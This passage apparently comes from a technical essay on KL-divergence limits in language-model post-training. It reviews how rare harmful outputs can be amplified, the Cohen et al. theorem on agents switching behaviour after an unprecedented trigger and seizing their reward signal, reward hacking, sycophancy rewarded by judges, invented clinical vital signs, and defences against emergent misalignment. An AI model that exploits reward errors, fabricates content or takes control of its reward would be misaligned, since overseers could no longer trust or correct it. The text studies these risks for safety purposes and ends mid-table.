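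Light tails on ordinary outputs don't rule out extreme rewards elsewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small model to attack a reward model by sending it raw token sequences, including nonsensical ones. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. The score from the attacked reward model kept rising with divergence, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

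The same happened when they made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth power or higher. The attack is an extreme case, because the reward model wasn't given the prompt and the training was designed to find the reward model's weaknesses. But it shows that sampling a reference model's ordinary outputs is a poor way to find the sequences with the most inflated scores.

For ordinary quality, a simple light-tailed model works well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under a KL limit of K nats, the average true reward can rise by at most σ√(2K). The amount of preference data sets a second limit on reward, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000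 comparisons and a large reward model standing in for human judgement, the best true reward followed this pattern closely.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the budget is set equal to the natural logarithm, and all the comparisons are relevant to each prompt, it is about 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 nats for 300,000. An event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model could then reach a probability of 51 per cent at the smaller budget and 93 per cent at the larger. A budget chosen to get the most quality out of a reward model therefore gives almost no protection against rare harms.

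### Accurate on average, wrong on rare outputs

Even with bounded or light-tailed rewards, a reward model can be very accurate on its training data and still give a rare harmful output a high reward. Lukas summarises a mathematical study of this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. The study measures regret, which is how far the trained policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. Low enough error on the training data guarantees low regret if the data distribution gives every possible output some probability. But the less likely the rarest output is, the smaller the error must be, and for a language model the required accuracy is unattainable.

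The study also proves that training with a KL penalty can lead to high regret even when the reward model predicts human preferences almost perfectly on the reference's outputs. Such a reward model exists if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference is sufficiently unlikely to give. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. These answers hardly ever appear in the training data, so a reward model can score them far too high with little effect on its average error.

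The formula for the optimum shows how small this error can be. Suppose ordinary answers should score 1 and a harmful answer with a reference rate of one in a million should score 0. A reward model scores everything correctly except the harmful answer, which it gives 2.84. Its average error on the reference's outputs is less than three millionths of a point, but with β = 0.1 the optimal model gives the harmful answer 99 per cent of the time. A rarer answer would need a higher score, but the required score increases only linearly with ln(1/p), while the average error falls almost in proportion to p.

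This worst-case result shows that a damaging reward model exists, not that ordinary training would produce it. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 would rule out the example, which uses a score of 2.84.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, found the problem in real models. In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and it repeated that answer 3.1 per cent of the time. A second model, acting as judge, rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the exact optimum for a penalty equivalent to β = 0.25, where the error rate was 37.7 per cent.

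They then tried to repair the judge by correcting its scores on a sample of answers. With 256 answers sampled from the original model, the optimum's error rate stayed above 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of the sampled answers were right and gave no information about the judge's mistake. When they sampled instead from a distribution that gave more weight to answers the judge might wrongly promote, 256 labels cut the error rate to 2.1 per cent. Labelling every answer took about 450 draws from that distribution and more than 14,000 from the original model.

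The wrong answers in the trivia experiment, at 3 per cent, are common compared with the harms in question here. In a simplified model, Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the number of ordinary samples needed is inversely proportional to the total probability of the bad outputs. Bad outputs with a total probability of one in a million would therefore require about 30,000 times as many samples as the wrong answers in the trivia experiment.

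### Would training sample them, and would anyone notice?

One reply to these results is that reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that it samples. *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper on training with automatically checked answers, similarly describes correct solutions deep in the tail as effectively invisible under finite sampling. In the attack experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one pass over the prompts produced 40,000 outputs. A run of that size has only a 4 per cent chance of including a given one-in-a-million event. If such an output did receive a reward large enough to change the policy, it would stand out in the training logs.

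This is a good reply to catastrophic Goodhart. In the first row of the table of heavy-tailed rewards, about one in 250 of the policy's outputs scores above 1,000, while the average score under the reference is 1.5. Anyone who looked at the highest scores would see these outputs. In the last row, the extreme outputs occur once in 16 million, so people might miss them, but most training runs would also sample them too rarely to learn them. A model would be an exception if it could work out which outputs score highly and produce them without having sampled them in training, but no experiment described here shows this.

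The reply is weaker for large training runs. A run of 10 million outputs will almost certainly include a one-in-a-million output, and each time training rewards that output, it becomes more likely to appear again. *The Invisible Leash* notes that training can raise outputs from negligible to observable probability. Training can also make an output more likely without sampling it, as in the farm-animal experiment by Bakman and colleagues.

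A harmful output doesn't stand out if the reward has an upper limit either, since a wrong score of 1 looks the same as a deserved one. Dandapanthula and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, even when the model had made them up. The researchers had the judge's instructions rewritten using eight labelled notes, then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

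When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent. When the notes came from the distribution designed to expose the judge's errors, the share fell to 1.0 per cent. Another language model, not a physician, counted the inventions. The original judge's completeness score rose during training in both cases, so a developer watching only that score would have thought both runs were successful.

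## What if the reference only imitates the behaviour we trust?

The ceiling on a harmful event depends on the event's rate under the reference model. Developers usually trust the people whose writing the reference model is trained to imitate, rather than the model itself. Those people would never give out a nerve-agent recipe, but if the model gives one out more often than they would, the ceiling depends on the model's higher rate. Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference can persist however much data the model learns from, and that reinforcement learning can exploit it.

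### Close to the reference, far from the people

A policy can be close to the reference, and the reference close to trusted people, while the policy's KL divergence from those people is infinite, because KL divergences do not combine the way distances do. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-option example. Suppose trusted people never choose the harmful option, the reference chooses it 5 per cent of the time, and the policy is identical to the reference. The policy's divergence from the reference is zero, and KL(people‖reference) is only 0.051 nats. But KL(policy‖people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the people never do. Replacing 5 per cent with a smaller positive number brings KL(people‖reference) closer to zero but leaves KL(policy‖people) infinite.

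The problem arises because training a model to predict human text minimises KL(people‖reference), the weaker direction, which hardly penalises the reference for behaviour that people rarely or never show. At 0.01 nats in that direction, an event with a one-in-a-million probability among the people can have a probability of 1 per cent under the reference. A policy within 0.1 nats of this reference can then raise that probability to 8 per cent. If the reference had matched the people exactly, the ceiling would have been 1.2 per cent.

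Developers can't read KL(people‖reference) off the training loss, because the loss also includes the unpredictability of the text itself. The lack of a triangle inequality is also a problem when a developer replaces the reference after each update, because the KL limits on the individual updates don't add up to a limit relative to the original reference.

### Why more data doesn't rule out simple behaviour

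The main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which starts with many candidate models of the person and gives each a weight. It raises the weights of candidates that predict the person's actions well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the candidates' predictions. Cohen and colleagues use an idealised version called Solomonoff induction, in which the candidates are all possible computer programs and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

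Suppose the imitator learns to write a doctor's emails, and candidate A predicts them well. Candidate B makes the same predictions as A for emails before 2030, but from then on writes only the word "yes". Both candidates assign the same probability to every email from before 2030, so those emails can't change the ratio of their weights, however many there are. If B's extra instructions take 20 bits, B has about a millionth of A's weight.

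Every other candidate has a similar partner, and together these partners hold at least about a millionth of the total weight. From 2030 on, the imitator therefore has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of always writing "yes", even if the doctor would never do so. A policy can make that behaviour certain with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats.

Theorem 1 replaces the one-word emails with a search for a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The extra program length, Δ bits, covers four things:

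- a description of an event that has not happened before, such as the arrival of 2030
- a description of the reward function
- a number that sets how much reward the search must find
- a fixed amount of code for running the search

The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. No likelihood ratio can then exceed 2^Δ, and the divergence is at most Δ ln 2 nats for the rest of the agent's life, whatever the environment does in response. (The published statement divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies. With natural logarithms, this makes the printed limit about twice as large as necessary.)

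This limit doesn't depend on the amount of training data. More data rules out some simple events as triggers because they have already happened, but new ones keep occurring. The trillionth action, for example, is easy to describe and is unprecedented when it arrives. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also imitate the reference until such an event occurs, using none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget at once.

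The theorem is about reward, and it applies to harm only if we also assume that nearly maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could seize control of its own reward signal and prevent people from taking it back. For an agent that can't do this, or whose reward is highest for harmless behaviour, the theorem gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

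### How small is the fixed cost?

A limit of 20 nats allows just under 29 bits of extra program length. Cohen and colleagues describe the code for the search as small but give no figure, and its length depends on the programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee a high-reward policy only within 693 nats. That is far above a 20-nat limit on a conversation, but an agent that averages 0.001 nats per token reaches it after 693,000 tokens.

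Smaller budgets still allow the behaviour some of the time. If Δ is 100 bits, the imitator's probability for the behaviour could be as low as 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even then, the exact ceiling implies that a policy with a budget of 0.1 nats could show the behaviour up to 0.16 per cent of the time.

Whether this applies to language models depends partly on how closely they resemble Solomonoff induction, which is disputed. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for the resemblance, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues against it. Cohen and colleagues call Solomonoff induction unrealistic, but treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, which better systems might approach.

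The argument still applies without a full resemblance, as long as the reference keeps some probability on simple behaviours in unfamiliar situations. An experiment can test for that directly.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was then nearly state of the art, as both the reference and part of the environment. In each episode, an agent played a teacher and Mixtral played a student. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

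The experimenters first tried an ordinary per-token penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard KL budget into the policy. At each token, the program sets how much of the remaining budget to use, then mixes the agent's proposed distribution with Mixtral's so that the result diverges from Mixtral's by that amount.

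With 20 nats per episode, the teacher learned to say nothing, and so did the student, whose empty replies scored a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one episode, and the teacher dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget trying to force silence but couldn't do so every time.

Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After a few silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. Similarly, the policy in the proof of Theorem 1 diverges from the reference once, to switch behaviour, and hardly at all afterwards.

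GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from Mixtral:

| Pair of teachers | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A longer episode leaves more text after the switch, so behaviour can change more even when the divergence per token is lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence rather than the per-token average.

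They also infer that the agents are further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If the rate is below that, making such a conversation certain takes more than 10 nats relative to people. Their guess is plausible, but nobody counted the conversations. The argument is also strongest if nearly all the agent's conversations fit the description. If only half did, the human rate would have to be below one in two billion to imply the same 10 nats.

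The experiment supports the claim that a modest KL budget can shift a language model to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple for other reasons, and a silent teacher is unhelpful rather than dangerous. They did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. The agent was a single trained layer on top of a fixed model.

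### Finding the cheap policy

The theorem shows that a policy with low KL divergence from the reference exists, but training still has to find it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. One model, which already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time, made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Another started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned.

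So with an all-or-nothing reward, a run of that size could not teach a behaviour that starts with a probability of one in a million. But Clay and colleagues found that a reward for partial progress could teach behaviours with almost no initial probability. The silent teacher had this kind of reward after every reply, so training could reinforce a single silent turn before the agent had ever sampled an entirely silent conversation.

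Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a behaviour that is not the reference's most common one. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained small models on mathematics solutions in several formats. One model initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in one format and 28 per cent in another, but soon switched to the less common one during reinforcement learning. When the researchers doubled the pretraining data in the first format, reinforcement learning favoured that format instead, and accuracy was lower. Both formats were common to begin with, so the result supports the general idea that reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviours, but does not show that it would amplify a rare harm.

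A tight enough limit would prevent most of this, but it can also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty reduced reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) on programming problems but also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

### Why not limit total variation instead?

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance. Their Theorem 2 shows that a policy maximising reward within a limit on total variation makes only the actions with the highest expected reward more likely than they are under the reference, even if the reference copies trusted behaviour perfectly. Moving one percentage point of probability adds the same total variation whichever action receives it, so the policy gains most by giving all the probability it moves to the best-scoring action. If the reward is wrong, that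 action may be one people would never take.

A KL budget is stricter about rare events than a total variation limit, because its ceiling on an event's probability is lower when the event is rarer under the reference. A total variation limit allows the same rise in probability however rare the event is.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to change the reference. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a "pessimistic" imitator that keeps a set of leading candidate models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one leading candidate gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, while another gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the person it is imitating what to do.

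If the true model of the person is among the leading candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Because the reference's probability is in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

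This remedy corrects the reference rate, but it fully rules out only actions the person would never take. A policy can still raise the rate of any other rare harm above the person's own rate, up to the exact ceiling.

The guarantee also depends on a threshold, α, that determines how many candidates count as leading. To keep the true model among the leading candidates with 99 per cent probability, α must be below a hundredth of the weight the imitator first gave that model. Nobody knows this weight in advance. The proof also doesn't apply if the true model isn't among the candidates at all.

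A lower α admits more candidates, and the imitator asks for help more often when they disagree more. The 2021 paper proves that the probability of asking eventually becomes small, but its bound is very loose. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidates chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help an average of 487 times, on about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the candidates started with equal weights, the bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method did well in this example, but the theorem does not usefully predict how often a larger system would ask.

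Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the leading candidates. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. If three models all made the same mistake, their outputs would agree and the system would not request help.

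Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, raised a different objection to Cohen and colleagues' plan. One wrote that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can judge results beyond their own abilities, such as a cure for malaria, even when the steps towards them look nothing like human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues partly agree. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible.

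### Asking without the Bayesian calculation

Later work also has the agent ask for help, but without the weighted candidates. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

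*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also seek reward. The agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has seen. Its rate of asking and its average shortfall against the mentor both approach zero. The agent needs a reliable measure of similarity between situations, which would be hard to define for conversations. The work is theoretical, and the bound on the average shortfall can shrink slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound falls by less than half over the first million steps.

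A cruder method is already usable. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents based on 12 language models to quit when they lacked confidence. Safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. But the model decides when to quit, so the method gives no bound when the model is confident and wrong.

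The practical method most similar to the pessimistic imitator is consensus sampling, introduced in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). It draws an output from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability for the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which models those are. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method so that it excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task.

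Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three image generators, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. The method returned no tampered pictures for any of the 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The test was easy because the tampering generator gave its own picture a probability of 1 and everything else zero.

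Long text is harder for the method because two harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same answer. Their overlap can shrink exponentially with length, and the method would then abstain almost every time. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short, constrained answers, such as yes/no answers or chemical formulas.

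## What happens when the reference is replaced after each update?

A limit on each update gives much weaker protection if the developer replaces the reference every time. Suppose the original model produces a harmful output once in a million times, and each update can move the model by at most 0.1 nats from its current reference. The first update can raise the rate to 1.2 per cent. If the updated model then becomes the reference, a second update can raise the rate to 8.7 per cent, and a third to 24 per cent. After eight updates, the model can produce the harmful output every time.

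If the developer instead keeps every version within 0.1 nats of the original model, the ceiling stays at 1.2 per cent however many updates there are.

### The ceiling after each update

The ceiling after several updates comes from applying the exact formula repeatedly, using each ceiling as the reference rate for the next update. The last column of the table shows what the ceiling would be if the divergences added up, so that three updates of 0.1 nats each would keep the model within 0.3 nats of the original.

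| Updates of 0.1 nats | Ceiling | Divergence from the original at that ceiling | Ceiling if divergences added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.9 nats | 2.2% |
| 3 | 24% | 2.7 nats | 3.2% |
| 5 | 66% | 8.5 nats | 5.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 13.8 nats | 7.8% |

The first update multiplies the event's probability by about 11,900, the second by 7.3 and the third by 2.7. The later updates can add so many percentage points because the event is no longer rare under the new reference.

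This is a worst case, in which every update favours the same harmful event. Updates that favour unrelated things would not have this effect, but a flaw that stays in the reward from one update to the next could. At Cursor's fastest release rate, one version every five hours, eight updates take 40 hours. (The limit of 0.1 nats is only an illustration, not Cursor's figure.)

### Why the divergences do not add up

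Call the original model π₀ and the next two versions π₁ and π₂. The log-ratio between π₂ and π₀ is the sum of the log-ratios for the two updates. Averaging over the outputs of π₂ gives

KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + Σ π₂(y) · ln( π₁(y)/π₀(y) )

The last term averages the log-ratios of the first update, weighted by the probabilities of π₂. Weighted by the probabilities of π₁, the average would be 0.1 nats. In the example, the first update gives harmful outputs a log-ratio of 9.4 nats. These make up 1.2 per cent of the outputs of π₁ and 8.7 per cent of those of π₂, so the last term is 0.8 nats and the total is 0.9 nats.

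The sizes of two successive updates don't, by themselves, limit the final model's KL divergence from the original reference. For example, Kwa and colleagues found a token sequence with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁸² under the reference. One update of 0.1 nats can raise that probability to about one in 13,000, and a second update of the same size can raise it to about one in 47. The second model is then 28.6 nats from the original. The divergence after two such updates grows without limit as the output's original probability gets smaller.

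For normal distributions, limiting the KL divergence of each of two steps also limits the total. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact worst case in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*. Two steps of 0.001 nats can lead to a total of 0.0041 nats, two steps of 0.1 to 0.498, and two steps of 1 to 8.14. For small steps the total is about four times one step, because KL divergence then behaves like a squared distance, which quadruples when the distance doubles. If each of 100 updates adds 0.001 nats by shifting the average of a normal distribution by the same amount in the same direction, the total is 10 nats, although the steps sum to only 0.1.

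The worst case that Xiao and colleagues found also involves rare outcomes. The newest distribution is wide and the original is narrow, so the newest often produces values that the original hardly ever does. Their bound is for normal distributions, so it does not apply to a language model's distribution over texts.

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) gives a condition under which KL divergences nearly add up. Large deviations of each update's log-ratio from its average must be about as rare as under a normal distribution. The first update in the example breaks this condition because its log-ratio is 9.4 nats on 1.2 per cent of outputs. A small KL divergence is therefore not evidence that the condition holds.

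Max divergences, which limit the largest likelihood ratio, do add up. The ratios of successive updates multiply, so three updates with a max divergence of 0.1 nats each can raise any event's probability by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. The one-in-a-million event therefore stays below 1.35 in a million. This guarantee also weakens with each update, and after 139 updates, or 29 days at one update every five hours, the upper bound on that event's probability exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. Rényi divergences of finite order, which lie between KL and max divergence, do not simply add, but *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves a weaker inequality that connects divergences of different orders.

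### Why developers replace the reference

A frozen reference can stop a model from improving. In Aouad and colleagues' model of reward, answer quality follows a normal distribution. With a limit of 0.1 nats from the original, average quality can rise by at most 0.45 standard deviations, no matter how many updates there are. If the reference is replaced after each update, average quality can rise by 0.45 standard deviations per update. After ten updates the gain is 4.5 standard deviations, but the model is 10 nats from the original.

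In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They observed that even with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, the KL term could come to dominate the objective as training went on, making the updates smaller. They therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy whenever validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. They also reset the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

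The training recipe had eight successive runs. When the first run was extended, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. Replacing the reference and resetting the optimizer allowed progress to resume. By the end, the model had improved on its starting point by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. It is hard to tell how much the new references contributed, because the optimizer was reset at the same time and later runs also changed the data, the rewards and the number of samples.

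DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so its KL penalty used 26 references in turn. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's past weights as the reference. If each step keeps 99 per cent of the old average, the original weights make up 37 per cent of the average after 100 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500. The reference therefore still moves away from the original, though more smoothly than if it were replaced all at once.

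### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for replacing the reference. They study training in which a model gives one complete response to each prompt and receives a bounded reward. They measure the model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best response. If the best response to a prompt has a probability of one in six, it takes six samples on average.

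Their first theorem concerns REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward. In the problem they construct, the original model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best response. During training the average reward rises steadily, but probability shifts from the best response to others until the best one is exponentially unlikely. Training then almost stops, because a response that the model hardly ever produces has little effect on the gradient. Getting within a small distance s of the best reward takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√s. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

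A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the policy to get within s of the best reward, the penalty's coefficient β can be at most proportional to s, because a larger β would keep the policy too close to the original model. A penalty that weak starts to pull the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially unlikely.

Replacing the reference allows the penalty to be strong in each round of training without limiting the final result. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is

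πₜ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(t·r(y)/β)

Replacing the reference after each update for t rounds produces the same policy that a single round would reach with a coefficient of β/t. The shortfall from the best reward is at most β · ln(C)/t, where C is the original model's coverage number. With C = 6 and β = 0.2, the shortfall is at most 0.36 after one round and 0.014 after 25.

Real training only approximates each round's optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that a similar guarantee holds if the errors are small enough. In the same example, the limit after 25 rounds is 0.02, provided that each round ends within about a millionth of a nat of its own optimum. For most prompts, the policy also stays at least half as likely as the original model to give a best response. Huang and colleagues show that simplified versions of common algorithms can achieve this in a number of steps that grows only as a power of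 1/s. The full results assume that training adjusts weights on fixed features and that the reward depends linearly on those features, and they don't cover agents that act over many turns.

The theory sets a lower limit on the probability of good responses but no upper limit on the probability of harmful ones. If the reward wrongly gives a harmful event a score of 1 and everything else 0, the event's probability rises by the same formula. With β = 0.2, a one-in-a-million probability rises to 0.015 per cent after one round, 2.2 per cent after two, 77 per cent after three and 99.8 per cent after four. A single round with a coefficient of 0.05 would have the same optimum as the four rounds, but replacing the reference can make that optimum much easier to reach in training.

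### Choices for a system that keeps learning

A developer who wants a guarantee relative to the original model can freeze it and require every new version to stay within a fixed KL budget measured against it. This proves the same ceiling on the probability of a harmful output for every version and needs no record of the steps in between. The drawback is that improvement has to stop once it needs more divergence than the budget allows. This happens early when a one-in-a-million event must stay below one in 100,000, because the total budget is then only 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats.

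One way to keep improving with a frozen reference is to restart training from the original model each time, with better rewards. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared this with continuing from the latest policy. The study trained a small language model in four rounds, with new simulated preferences collected before each one. Restarting was robust but left less room for optimisation, while runs that continued from earlier policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting also discards the computation spent on earlier policies. The study measured average quality, so it gives no direct evidence about rare harms.

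Another option is to replace the reference after each update and record how far each new model diverges from the one before. KL divergences can't simply be added across updates. The developer has to calculate the highest probability the event could have after each update and use that as the reference probability for the next. Suppose the aim is again to keep a one-in-a-million event below one in 100,000, this time over ten updates. If each update can raise the maximum probability by the same factor, 1.26, the KL limit is 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ nats for the first update and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the tenth. The ten limits sum to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ nats, a thirteenth of the single limit with a frozen reference. Max divergences can be added, so the limits for the ten updates can total 2.3 nats.

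Any such divergence ledger eventually reaches its limit. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) addresses a similar problem with repeated statistical tests. Comparing each new version only with the last approved one let small permitted losses accumulate until the software was clearly worse than at the start. One of the paper's remedies compares each version with all earlier approved ones and uses part of a fixed error allowance on each test. The policy restores that part after a set period, because otherwise the allowance would run out and approvals would almost stop. A divergence ledger can't safely do the same, because the changes from old updates remain in the model.

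The third choice is to test each new reference. If the developer shows that the new model also produces the harmful event at most once in a million outputs, the ceiling for the next update returns to 1.2 per cent. This allows unlimited improvement, but showing such a low rate by random sampling takes about three million outputs with none harmful. If the developer samples only 3,000 outputs and finds none harmful, the test shows only that the rate is below one in 1,000, and the next update's ceiling is 3.7 per cent.

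The KL limit is useful for versions deployed before their tests finish, but it adds no evidence about a version that has passed its own test. Suppose testing takes 25 hours and a new version is deployed every five hours. If each of the five untested updates can move 0.1 nats from the one before, the upper bound on the newest version's rate of harmful outputs is 66 per cent. If all five must stay within 0.1 nats of the last tested version, the bound is 1.2 per cent.

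## What does anchoring do to harmful behaviour in experiments?

In experiments, a KL penalty often limits harmful behaviour more than the worst-case bound guarantees. Adding one to training has cut some kinds of misbehaviour by more than 90 per cent. But the harms in those experiments were common, and the stronger penalties also stopped models from learning things their developers wanted.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

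Kaczér and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing several defences against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on four sets of 5,400 harmful examples: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. They asked each model general questions and questions from its training domain, and used another language model to score the answers.

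Averaged over the four sets, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to 18.8 per cent of the general questions, up from 0.08 per cent before fine-tuning. With a KL penalty towards the original model, weighted by a coefficient of 0.1, the rate was about 1.6 per cent. On a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the same penalty lowered the rate from 30.3 to 2.8 per cent.

An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent, so a defence could lower the misalignment rate by making the model write nonsense. The KL penalty instead reduced incoherent answers to the general questions from 18.1 to 1.3 per cent.

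The next table shows what happened to the smaller model as the penalty got stronger, again averaged over the four sets.

| KL coefficient | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

As the penalty increases, broad harm falls before narrow harm. At a penalty of 0.03, the models misbehaved on general questions a little over half as often as without one, but their behaviour in the training domain had hardly changed. At 0.3, the test detected no broad harm, and most of the narrow harm had disappeared.

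Most of these rates come from a single training run. The paper reports both 2.2 and 3.0 per cent for legal advice at a coefficient of 0.1, so small differences between rows mean little.

The narrow harm also fell, because this penalty covered the harmful training examples, unlike Turner and colleagues' penalty, which left out the training domain.

### How the other defences compare

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with these alternatives:

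- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activations instead of its outputs.
- Persona vectors add an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, and drops the instruction afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary harmless examples, here 5 per cent of the training data. A refined version selects examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

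The table gives harm rates for the 7-billion-parameter model and accuracy on three harmless tasks. The first task is arithmetic with the meanings of plus and times swapped, the second is answering questions in Faroese, and the third is school mathematics, which a 3-billion-parameter model learned by reinforcement learning.

| Defence | General harm | Domain harm | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
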